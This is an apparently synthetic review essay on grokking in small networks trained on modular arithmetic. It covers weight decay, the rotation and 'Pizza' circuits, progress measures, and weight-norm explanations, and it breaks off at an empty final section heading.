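# How network complexity changes during grokking, from memorised table to algorithm

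## Grokking, and what it means for complexity to track, cause or accompany it

Grokking is when a neural network starts to generalise to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) coined the term in *Grokking* after seeing this happen in small networks trained to fill in the tables of arithmetic operations. Such a network soon answers every training example correctly but does no better than chance on the others, which looks like memorising. Thousands of training steps later, with no new data, it starts to get the others right.

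Several measures of a network's complexity rise while it memorises and fall around the time it generalises. The fall could mean that the network has replaced a long list of answers with a short rule, and that it generalises because it became simpler. But the measures could also fall for reasons that have little to do with the rule.

### The experiment

Modular addition wraps round, as hours do on a clock. The value of a + b mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p, so 100 + 50 gives 37 when p is 113. There are then 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, which fill a square table with one answer per cell. The experimenter trains the network on a random selection of cells and tests it on the rest. Power and colleagues gave the network each number as a separate abstract symbol, so it starts with no information that 5 follows 4, or that the symbols are numbers at all. It can learn about a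 symbol only from the equations that contain it, and the researchers compared the task to a Sudoku.

The network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For each pair, it produces a score, called a logit, for every possible answer, and a fixed formula converts these logits into probabilities. The training loss is the average, over the training pairs, of minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. It reaches zero only if the network assigns probability 1 to the correct answer on every training pair. At each step, an optimiser adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and in many of these experiments every step uses the whole set, so a step and an epoch are the same. Accuracy is a cruder measure than loss because it counts only how often the correct answer has the highest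 logit. Test accuracy is the accuracy on the held-back pairs, which never influence the weights.

Weight decay is a further rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. AdamW, the optimiser in most of this work, multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate (the step size) and λ is the weight decay setting. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the shrinkage is 0.1% per step. This compounds, so after 10,000 steps a weight that receives no gradient from the loss has lost more than 99.99% of its size.

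Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used those two values. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small network of the same type as those behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 pairs, or about 3,830. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

The best-known run by Power and colleagues is more extreme. Their two-layer transformer, with about 400,000 parameters, learned division mod 97 from half the table. It fitted the training set in under 1,000 steps, barely generalised before step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to do as well on the held-out half. They used no weight decay, which counts against any theory that grokking requires it.

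### When grokking occurs

The delay between fitting the training set and generalising occurs with training sets of intermediate size. Power and colleagues found it typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network would generalise within the allotted steps. When they trained a network to compose permutations of five objects using 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%, while the time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plentiful data, Nanda and colleagues saw training and test loss fall together. Power and colleagues got no generalisation on some operations, including x³ + xy² + y mod 97, for which even 95% of the table was not enough.

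Weight decay also works only within a range, and networks fail differently above and below it. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained on 20% of the pairs for addition mod 97 and measured the delay between 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained on half the pairs for the same task. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, used a transformer with only 12,000 parameters on addition mod 10.

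| Study | Network | Too little decay | Working range | Too much decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manir and Rupa | Four-layer perceptron (plain layers, no attention), simple gradient descent | 0.00001: fits the training set, never groks | 0.0001 to 0.001: all 9 runs grok, mean delay falling from 220,000 to about 25,000 steps | 0.002: cannot fit the training set |
| Manir and Rupa | One-layer transformer, AdamW | 0.01: never groks | 0.1 to 5: all 15 runs grok, mean delay between about 203,000 and 24,000 steps | None found up to 5 |
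| Verma | Four-layer transformer, AdamW | Below about 0.016: almost never groks | 0.1 to 2: roughly 90–100% grok, in 1,090 epochs falling to 83 | 10: attention patterns collapse into one |
| Ootani | Two-layer transformer, AdamW | 0 and 0.01: 20% and 27% grok | 0.1: 90% grok | 1: none grok |

The settings do not carry over from one row to another. The best value for Manir and Rupa's transformer was 5,000 times the best for their perceptron. They attribute this to how AdamW rescales gradients. Learning rate matters too. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for one small network on addition mod 23. Besides grokking and lasting memorisation, the map has a region where the network fits the training set but later loses that fit, and another where it never fits the set. Every run used the same random seed, which fixes the initial weights,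 so the exact borders may well shift with a different seed.

Another constraint can take the place of weight decay in producing grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or some other regularisation (any device that restrains the weights during training). Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, tested all sixteen combinations of four on-off changes to a one-layer transformer on addition mod 113, with ten runs each of up to 50,000 epochs. Of the eight combinations without weight decay, six never grokked. The other two, which both rescaled the network's internal vectors and the rows of its output matrix to length one, grokked in 19 of 20 runs, at around 1,000 epochs on average. The unmodified network, with weight decay on, grokked in only 2 of 10 runs. A failure to grok shows only that the network did not grok in the training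 time allowed, and the division run of 2022 needed more than 50,000 epochs.

Larger networks do not always grok more reliably. Verma's smallest model, with 0.82 million parameters, grokked consistently at a weight decay of 1, while the 85-million-parameter model collapsed at the same setting. In separate runs by Hampton and colleagues, one-layer networks grokked in 8 of 25 cases and two-layer networks in all 25. Manir and Rupa report that four-layer perceptrons failed in all 5 runs and attribute this largely to depth. Too much weight decay seems a more likely cause, because those networks never fitted their training data, and a wider four-layer perceptron with a quarter of the weight decay grokked every time.

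The delay also depends on the task. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), test accuracy rose along with training accuracy when networks learned sparse parity (whether the number of ones among a few chosen bits is odd), so there was no delay. In the same experiments, multiplication mod 97 took about 3.5 times as long to grok as addition. Manir and Rupa, who left out the pairs containing zero, found multiplication slightly quicker than addition. Their result is less surprising because, as Power and colleagues had pointed out, multiplication mod p without zero is addition mod p − 1 with the symbols renamed.

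Grokking also depends on chance. Of five runs of Manir and Rupa's two-layer perceptron, identical except for the random seed, four grokked after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and one failed to grok. Ootani kept each seed fixed and changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the machine adds numbers and hence the rounding. This flipped the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, though the number of successes only rose from 74 to 81. A complexity curve from a single run is therefore weak evidence about grokking in general.

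Generalisation also does not always last. Hampton and colleagues trained 25 unmodified two-layer networks to 50,000 epochs. Of these, 22 later dropped to 95% test accuracy or below at least once, although 23 finished above 95%. Verma followed 20 runs for 20,000 epochs, and 16 kept their generalisation to the end.

### Tables and mechanisms

A *table*, or memorising solution, is a setting of the weights that stores the training answers separately and fails on unseen inputs. A *mechanism*, or algorithmic solution, is a setting that computes the answer by a rule valid for all inputs; for modular addition the rule usually involves rotations round a circle. Complexity might be expected to fall when a network moves from a table to a mechanism, because a table grows with the training set while the rule stays the same length. Listing 3,830 answers with 113 possibilities each takes about 26,000 bits,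 and doubling the training set doubles that figure.

Training accuracy doesn't distinguish a memorised table from an algorithm, because both score 100% on the training pairs. Training loss helps little, since either can bring it close to zero. The two differ in their accuracy on the held-back pairs and in their weights.

Test accuracy can also fail to show what a network has learned, because a network can hold the memorised table and the algorithm at once. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on half the pairs for p = 113 after replacing up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. No rule yields those wrong answers, so a network can fit them only by storing them. Wide networks did store them, and when the corruption was heavy, they did poorly on clean test pairs. Liu and Lu then broke each neuron's weights into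 waves of different frequencies, kept the strongest wave and deleted the others. Test accuracy became nearly perfect. The deleted part, run by itself, still reproduced many of the wrong answers.

The offsets of the waves are evidence that this filter does not create the rule, even though it forces every neuron into the shape of a known solution. The filter leaves the offsets unchanged, and training had already aligned them as that solution requires. Liu and Lu also tried to separate the memorised table from the mechanism by keeping some neurons and removing others. This helped far less than the filter, so the table and the mechanism appear to be spread across the same neurons.

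Wrong answers in the training data force a network to keep its memorised table. Ordinary grokking has no such pressure, but the table and the algorithm can still coexist. Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm's mechanism largely in place well before test accuracy jumped. The jump marks when the mechanism *takes over*, meaning that the network's answers on unseen pairs start to follow it, though it may have formed long before.

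### Three readings of falling complexity

"Complexity" can refer to several quantities. Weight norm measures the overall size of the weights. Other measures count the bits needed to store the compressed network, the linear pieces that make up its function, or the independent directions its weight matrices use (effective rank). The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the allowed loss decreases. These measures need not move together, so a result about one may not hold for another. Each of the following readings is therefore a claim about a single measure.

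A complexity measure **tracks** grokking if it falls when, and only when, the algorithm replaces the memorised table. A network that groks with no fall in the measure would refute a claim of tracking, as would one in which the measure falls but the answers on unseen pairs stay wrong. Hampton and colleagues report something close to both for the effective rank of the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input symbols). In ten unmodified networks it fell from about 72 to 23, but only two of them generalised. Ten modified networks, which had unit-length internal vectors and no weight decay, all generalised and ended with an effective rank of about 80. The two groups differed in several settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference. The modified networks also generalised so early that they may never have formed much of a memorised table.

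A complexity measure **causes** grokking if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes whether or when the mechanism takes over. *Omnigrok* (2022) gives a causal account for weight norm, attributing the delay to a region of large norms where weights can fit the training set but fail on the test set. A causal account of a given measure would be wrong if experimenters raised and lowered the measure substantially and neither the share of runs that grok nor the time they take changed. Holding everything else fixed is hard. Varying weight decay, for example, does not isolate the norm, because weight decay can affect much else. Hampton and colleagues had the same difficulty when they rescaled the internal vectors, which cut the mean time to grok from 24,680 epochs to 660 in one matched pair of settings. The rescaling changed both the geometry of those vectors and the size of the logits,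 and they concluded that they could not tell from their data which of the two mattered.

Complexity **accompanies** grokking if the fall in the measure and the algorithm's takeover from the memorised table both result from something else, such as weight decay, and an experimenter can separate them. It should then be possible to hold the measure constant and still get grokking by increasing weight decay, or to lower the measure some other way without causing grokking. If holding the measure constant cancels the effect of weight decay, this claim is false, because weight decay then acts through the measure.

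A measure can track the takeover perfectly whether it causes the takeover or only accompanies it, so collecting more training curves will not distinguish the two. Timing settles a few cases, because a measure that starts to fall only after test accuracy has risen cannot have caused the rise. A cause also does not have to track the takeover. For example, a low weight norm from the first step might speed up grokking even if the norm does not fall when the mechanism takes over.

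## What the network contains before, during and after the change

Researchers have to know what the mechanism is before they can tell when it develops, as distinct from when test accuracy rises. Nanda and colleagues identified the mechanism for addition mod 113 by studying the weights of a trained one-layer transformer, then looked for the same computation at earlier points in its training.

### Addition as rotation

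The transformer places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. This works because a full turn returns to the starting point, just as adding 113 changes nothing mod 113. The network uses several circles at once. On each circle, consecutive numbers are k/113 of a full turn apart, where the whole number k is the circle's frequency. The main run had five *key frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

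If w = 2πk/113 is the angle of one step, the network does the following at each key frequency:

1. The embedding converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and neuron layers multiply these values and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
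3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The logit for c is a weighted sum of these last cosines over the key frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

For example, 100 + 50 is 37 mod 113. At frequency 14, the number 100 lies 14 × 100/113 = 12.389 turns round the circle. Only the fraction of a turn matters, so 100 is at 140.2°. Likewise, 50 is at 70.1°. Their cosines are −0.768 and 0.341, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.940. The cosine of the sum is (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864, and the sine is (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.504. These are the cosine and sine of 210.3°, the angle of 37, so 37 scores 0.864² + 0.504² = 1.

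One frequency is not enough, because 29 lies only about 3° from 37 on this circle and scores 0.998. But 29 lies almost opposite 37 at frequency 35, where it scores −0.990. With all five frequencies weighted equally, 37 scores 5 and 29 scores about 1.4. The number 21 scores above 0.96 at both 14 and 35, but the other three frequencies bring its total down to about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by replacing parts of the network with the formula. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million logits. Replacing the logits with that sum lowered test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so what the formula leaves out was mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the sines and cosines of the key frequencies, loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among 113 answers (4.73). Four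 more runs with other seeds used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Any table of logits over all pairs (a, b) can be written as a sum of waves in a and b. Nanda and colleagues used this decomposition to measure the mechanism and the memorised table separately during training.

The **restricted loss** is the loss computed after deleting everything from the logits except the constant term and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It is low once the mechanism can answer correctly by itself, even if the memorised table still outweighs it in the full network.

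**Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after the key frequencies are deleted and everything else is kept. A memorised table is spread over all frequencies, so deleting five does it little harm, but the mechanism depends entirely on those five and stops working. Excluded loss is therefore low while the network's answers on the training pairs come from the table, and it rises as those answers come to depend on the mechanism.

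Both measures depend on the key frequencies of the finished network, so researchers can compute them only after training, and only for a task whose mechanism they already understand.

### Three phases

Nanda and colleagues used these two losses to divide the main run into three phases. They plotted the sum of the squared weights, which rises and falls with the weight norm because it is the norm squared.

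| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Low |
| Test loss | High | Flat and high | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Weight norm | Rises | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), an earlier account of the same research, describes the weight norm rising as the network memorises, until weight decay balances the pressure to fit the data better. All five runs finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times, so the other boundaries apply only to the main run.

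For 8,000 epochs, the network was changing how it produced its training answers while training loss and test loss stayed flat. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five key frequencies, the network got unseen pairs right well before the unfiltered network did.

Weight decay seems to matter for building the mechanism as well as for the cleanup. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the mechanism never formed. Weight decay may favour the mechanism over the table because the mechanism can produce the same logits with smaller weights.

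### What the steep fall in norm marks

The norm falls most steeply just as test accuracy jumps. This steep fall probably marks mainly the removal of the memorised table, while the gentler decline before it accompanied the formation of the mechanism. By epoch 9,400 excluded loss had almost stopped rising, so the training answers already depended on the mechanism about as much as they ever would, but the table was still spoiling the answers on unseen pairs. Restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the mechanism was still improving then.

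Total norm is also an unreliable way to date changes in the network, because it can fall while part of the network grows. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) observed this in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, using a sparse parity task in which the answer was the parity of three bits out of 40. Their network had 1,000 hidden neurons and 1,000 training examples, and it grokked, unlike the parity networks in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. At each stage of training, the researchers removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same, then counted the neurons left. The count dropped by orders of magnitude as the network began to generalise, and in five runs it ended at 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8.

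Merrill and colleagues traced these neurons back through training. Their average norm was similar to that of the other neurons until shortly before test accuracy jumped. It then grew rapidly, while the norm of the others slowly decayed. In this network, the mechanism formed through a rise in norm confined to a handful of neurons.

Training produced a small mechanism, but not the smallest one. Eight neurons are enough to recognise the eight possible patterns of three bits, and Merrill and colleagues constructed a version with six. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the runs found it.

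Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, determined when the mechanism formed without needing the frequencies of the finished network. At successive points in training, they fitted a new output layer to the hidden layer's outputs, using only the training pairs, and tested it on the held-out pairs. If the new output layer generalises and the network's own output layer does not, the hidden layer already contains what is needed to generalise.

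One study trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition mod 31 and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a window chosen before these runs began. During this window, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. With their output layers refitted, the networks reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates earlier than they did without refitting. The share of variation in the hidden layer that depended only on the sum a + b rose from about 2% to 12% over the window.

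This supports the order Nanda and colleagues found, in which useful features form before the network answers unseen pairs correctly. But the optimiser was unusual. Apart from weight decay, each update has a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving while the loss barely changes. The loss also levelled off clearly above zero. In one-block transformers trained in a similar way on addition mod 89 and 113, training loss rose while held-out accuracy approached 100%. Training loss is evidently a poor guide to when the mechanism forms, though these experiments are weaker evidence of how long the lag is under AdamW.

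A measure of size can also fall because the mechanism itself is shrinking. *MINAR* (2026) describes a network trained to carry out the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths through a graph. By about epoch 1,000, the network did well on test data and contained a circuit that generalised, but that circuit was much larger than the final one. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights then pruned its connections, and the part that survived could not do the task alone until about epoch 3,000. In another of the paper's networks, the minimal circuit appeared only around epoch 18,000.

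The early circuit needed the extra connections to work, so they were not left over from a memorised table. The network did not grok, because it generalised almost as soon as it fitted its training data. The result is still a warning that a late fall in complexity during grokking may come from removing a memorised table, compressing a mechanism, or both.

### Table and mechanism in one network

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) used wrong training answers, as Liu and Lu did, to keep a table and a mechanism in the same network. They replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones, then trained two-layer networks with 500 hidden neurons on half the pairs for addition mod 97. A network trained without weight decay reproduced nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and answered nearly all the unseen pairs correctly.

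Doshi and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron's weights were concentrated on a single frequency. The neurons fell into two groups, one strongly wavelike and one not. Removing the least wavelike neurons one by one erased the wrong answers and left test accuracy high. When the most wavelike neurons were removed first, test accuracy fell and the wrong answers remained. This suggests that the memorised table and the algorithm occupied different neurons in this network.

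Liu and Lu had much less success in separating memorisation from generalisation by neuron. The activation function may explain some of the difference. Doshi and colleagues used neurons that square their input, which allow an exact solution with one frequency per neuron. Networks that both memorise and generalise probably do not always use separate neurons for each.

With enough weight decay, the networks lost the table, but surprisingly only after they had generalised. They first reached high accuracy on both training and test pairs. Training accuracy then dropped suddenly from 100% to about 65%, as the networks stopped reproducing the corrupted answers and gave the true ones instead. These results show that a network doesn't always need to remove the table to generalise, even though test accuracy rose as the table disappeared in the run that Nanda and colleagues studied. Removal probably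 matters only where the table interferes with the answers on unseen pairs.

A network can also stop using a table without deleting it. Doshi and colleagues tried batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the output of each neuron during training. The memorising neurons remained, but the network reduced their output and increased that of the wavelike neurons. A count of memorising neurons would have shown little change, even though the predictions changed. By contrast, a weight decay of 20 removed the table but kept shrinking the weights after the network had generalised. This eventually destroyed the mechanism too, and accuracy on both training and test pairs fell to chance.

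Later work raises the question of whether a table is a separate object. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5% of its 40,000 training examples. By step 4,000, the network gave the correct first digit of the sum for nearly all the corrupted examples, although it had never seen the correct answers to them. It began to memorise the wrong digits only after step 5,000.

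After learning a wrong answer, the network still seems to work out the correct sum and then override it. Du and colleagues decoded each layer as if it were the last. On corrupted examples, the second layer gave the correct digit about half the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. One layer later, the correct digit appeared about 0% of the time and the memorised one about 100%. In a second task, which required chaining two facts about people, they erased the intermediate person from the network's activations. This damaged its recall of memorised wrong answers, even though pure recall does not require that person.

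These networks generalised before they memorised, and only a few of their training answers were wrong, so the result may not apply to grokking. Where it does hold, memorised answers are corrections added to the mechanism, and there is no separate table whose complexity one could measure.

Before ordinary grokking, the memorised table can also include a simple rule. Nanda and Lieberum pointed out that a network can memorise addition twice as efficiently if it uses the fact that a + b = b + a. Merrill and colleagues found evidence that networks do this. In transformers learning addition, test accuracy before grokking was already above chance and matched the share of test pairs whose reversed version was in the training set. For division, where the order matters, it was close to zero. Some compression can therefore happen well before the main change, and it could show up in a complexity measure.

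### One task, several circuits

Nanda and colleagues trained networks with weight decay and found variants of the same algorithm in every one that generalised. Other networks solve modular addition differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method of adding angles the Clock and identifies a second method, the Pizza.

The Pizza also places the numbers on circles, but it takes the midpoint between a and b instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 12 and 5 all add up to 5, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the midpoint's line. The Clock has to multiply values from a and b, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which simple neurons can compute.

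The two methods produce different logits at a given frequency:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle, and is zero when they are opposite each other. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one are closer together on another.

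Zhong and colleagues tested this on addition mod 59. When they isolated single circles in a transformer with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. This transformer answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with only one circle and 91.4% with three. A transformer with normal attention behaved like a Clock and scored 100% with three. Networks switched sharply between the two methods as the researchers varied attention strength and network width. Some networks used neither method, and some ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel.

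The Pizza network also had three extra circles that worked better on the pairs its main circles handled badly. By the end of training they contributed little, and using them alone gave only 16.7% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles formed early to compensate for the main circles' weaknesses and that weight decay later pruned them from the computation. If so, this is another case of a mechanism shrinking after it has formed.

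*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a few small remainders can identify a number. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

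113 is prime, so it has no smaller factors to supply such remainders. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. A neuron with a single frequency responds to a band of answers that lie close together on its circle. Another frequency puts the numbers in a different order, so its bands contain different answers. The correct answer is the one that falls within a band for every frequency.

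They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network adds m cosines with equal weight, at frequencies drawn at random. The correct answer then beats every rival by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. The networks of Nanda and colleagues used three to five. The required number grows only with the logarithm of n, and McCracken and colleagues found the same growth in trained Clocks, Pizzas and plain networks without attention.

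Their evidence covers networks of one to four layers, with prime and composite moduli. Replacing neurons with the idealised waves generally preserved accuracy, although the deeper layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. The claim of a single algorithm depends on the level of description, because they deliberately ignore how the weights compute each wave. That detail matters for complexity because some measures, such as weight norm, depend on the weights themselves. A Clock and a Pizza may well have different norms even if they share an abstract algorithm.

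The number of frequencies a network uses depends on its architecture as well as the task. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use all the available frequencies, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. Theorists have proved this solution optimal by one criterion. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. Complexity therefore need not fall to the same level in every network that finds a rule that solves the task.

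### An objection from compositional reasoning

In modular addition, the network replaces one way of producing the training answers with another. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* that grokking can happen without this replacement. Their network had to combine two facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", to work out when Barack's wife was born. They generated 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities and trained the network on each fact individually. They also trained it on two-step questions, but none that involved a reserved 5% of the facts. They then tested it on two-step questions that involved those reserved facts.

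They used a transformer that applies the same weights at successive layers, so that it could look up the second fact the same way as the first. The model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, its middle layers began to produce the correct linking entity (Michelle, in the example) for the test questions. Its final answers stabilised only after a million steps.

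He and colleagues then trained another network with extra two-step questions that used every reserved fact in both positions. This network did not have the long delay. Within 300,000 steps, all its correct answers to test questions passed through the linking entity, as in the grokked network. They also report that this path exists early in training for facts that appear in two-step training questions. In their view, grokking slowly connects the remaining facts to the existing path.

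The shared path is a weak objection by itself. In modular addition, networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised without delay and still learned to add by rotation. The path's early appearance is a more serious objection. If the network never answered its two-step training questions from a table, there was no table for a mechanism to replace, and any fall in complexity during the delay would need another explanation. The network also has to keep all 40,000 single facts, however well it learns to combine them, because they are arbitrary and no rule can replace them.

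He and colleagues also produced what they call fake grokking by adding questions that used the reserved facts only in the second position. Test accuracy still rose late, but the answers did not pass through the linking entity. When they then taught the networks new facts, those with the expected path could often use a new fact at once as the first step of a question, though not as the second. The fake-grokked network memorised the new facts but did not learn to combine them. A late rise in test accuracy therefore does not prove that the expected mechanism has formed.

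These results come from transformers that share weights between layers, and He and colleagues do not expect them to extend to standard transformers, which appear unable to generalise on this task even after long training. The results limit how far the account of modular addition applies elsewhere, but they do not undermine it for modular addition itself, where the restricted and excluded losses show that the network switches from one computation to another to produce the training answers.

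## Weight norm and why memorising becomes the costlier solution

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so a network with only two weights, 3 and 4, has a norm of 5. It is quick to compute, and weight decay lowers it directly. The rise and fall in the norm that Nanda and colleagues plotted therefore suggests a simple explanation of grokking, in which a memorised table needs larger weights than an algorithm and weight decay gradually replaces the table with the algorithm.

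### What the norm leaves out

Two networks can give the same answers and have very different norms. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that multiplying the weights of one ReLU layer by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged. If two layers each have a norm of 10, their combined norm is about 14. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second's by 10 raises the combined norm to about 100.

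Weight decay makes this less of a problem in practice. The rescaled version of two such layers has the smallest total norm when the layers have equal norms, and weight decay tends to pull the weights towards that version. But *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) notes that rescaling is only one way to change the weights without changing the function. Correcting for it therefore does not make a measure reliable.

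Scaling up all the layers together changes the logits, but not which answer has the highest one. In a three-layer ReLU network with no bias terms, doubling every weight doubles the norm and multiplies every logit by eight, but accuracy stays the same. A norm is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the logits are.

A falling weight norm does not prove that a network has become simpler, because small weights can still store a lot of information. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) describes the capacity of a single positive weight as log(M/δ), where M is the largest value it can take and δ is its precision. A weight between 0 and 1 with steps of 0.001 can take about 1,000 values, which is about 10 bits. If the range shrinks to 0.1 and the steps to 0.0001, the weight still holds about 10 bits. Weight decay limits M but not δ, and DeMoss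 and colleagues report that networks trained with weight decay do store information in such fine detail.

### Training and test loss at each norm

For its causal account, *Omnigrok* measured the loss that networks reach at different weight norms. In each run, the researchers rescaled the weights to a chosen norm after every training step and recorded the final training and test loss. Training loss is high at small norms and close to zero beyond a certain point, so its curve against norm is L-shaped. Test loss is high at both ends and low in between, so its curve is U-shaped. The researchers call the low stretch the Goldilocks zone.

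A network that starts above this zone soon fits its training data, after which the gradient of the loss is close to zero and the weights move mainly because of weight decay. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the norm takes about

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

steps to shrink from its starting value w₀ to the Goldilocks zone at w_c. Halving the weight decay should double the delay. With no weight decay or other regularisation, the network should never generalise.

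In one test of this, a small network learned to imitate another, randomly initialised network from 100 examples. When it started at twice the usual weight norm, it never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with a weight decay of 0.03, and generalised much sooner with a weight decay of 1. The time to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay, but the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it. When the network started at half the usual norm, it generalised quickly even without weight decay.

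Large initial weights also produced grokking outside arithmetic. One network grokked handwritten digits after the researchers enlarged its initial weights and cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000. A film-review classifier that started at six times the usual norm fitted its training data within about 100 steps and began to generalise around step 1,000, though less abruptly than networks do on arithmetic. A third network, trained to predict a property of molecules, started at three times the usual norm, and its test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000. It had no weight decay, so the researchers infer that training itself had some regularising effect. These experiments show that large initial weights can delay generalisation, but they do not isolate the effect of the norm, because larger weights also change the size of the network's initial outputs.

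Addition modulo p produces grokking with ordinary initial weights. *Omnigrok* attributes this to the embeddings. While they are random, the rest of the network has to treat roughly p² pairs as separate cases, which requires a large norm. Once the embeddings are orderly, there are only about p cases, and a much smaller norm is enough. An initial norm that suits random embeddings is therefore too large for orderly ones. In a transformer with the same settings as Nanda and colleagues' model, the norm had fallen below its initial value by the time the network generalised.

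The formula above gives too short a delay for this task. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, weight decay alone would halve the norm in about 700 steps, but in the main run of Nanda and colleagues, generalisation came about 8,000 steps after memorisation. *Omnigrok* offers a possible explanation, based on a simplified model of ordinary addition. In that model, the norm first shrinks freely until the weights are barely large enough to fit the training data. After that, shrinking the weights further would raise the training loss unless the embeddings also became more orderly, so the norm falls only as they do. Weight decay drives both stages, so the total delay is still inversely proportional to it.

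The researchers found this relationship in transformers learning modular addition, over about two orders of magnitude of weight decay, but it doesn't seem to hold everywhere. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a formula to 297 runs in which perceptrons with two hidden layers grokked modular addition or division. Time to generalise varied with weight decay λ as λ^−0.64, so doubling the weight decay shortened it by a factor of about 1.6. It varied with learning rate η as η^−0.50, whereas the account in *Omnigrok* would predict η^−1.

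### Circuit efficiency

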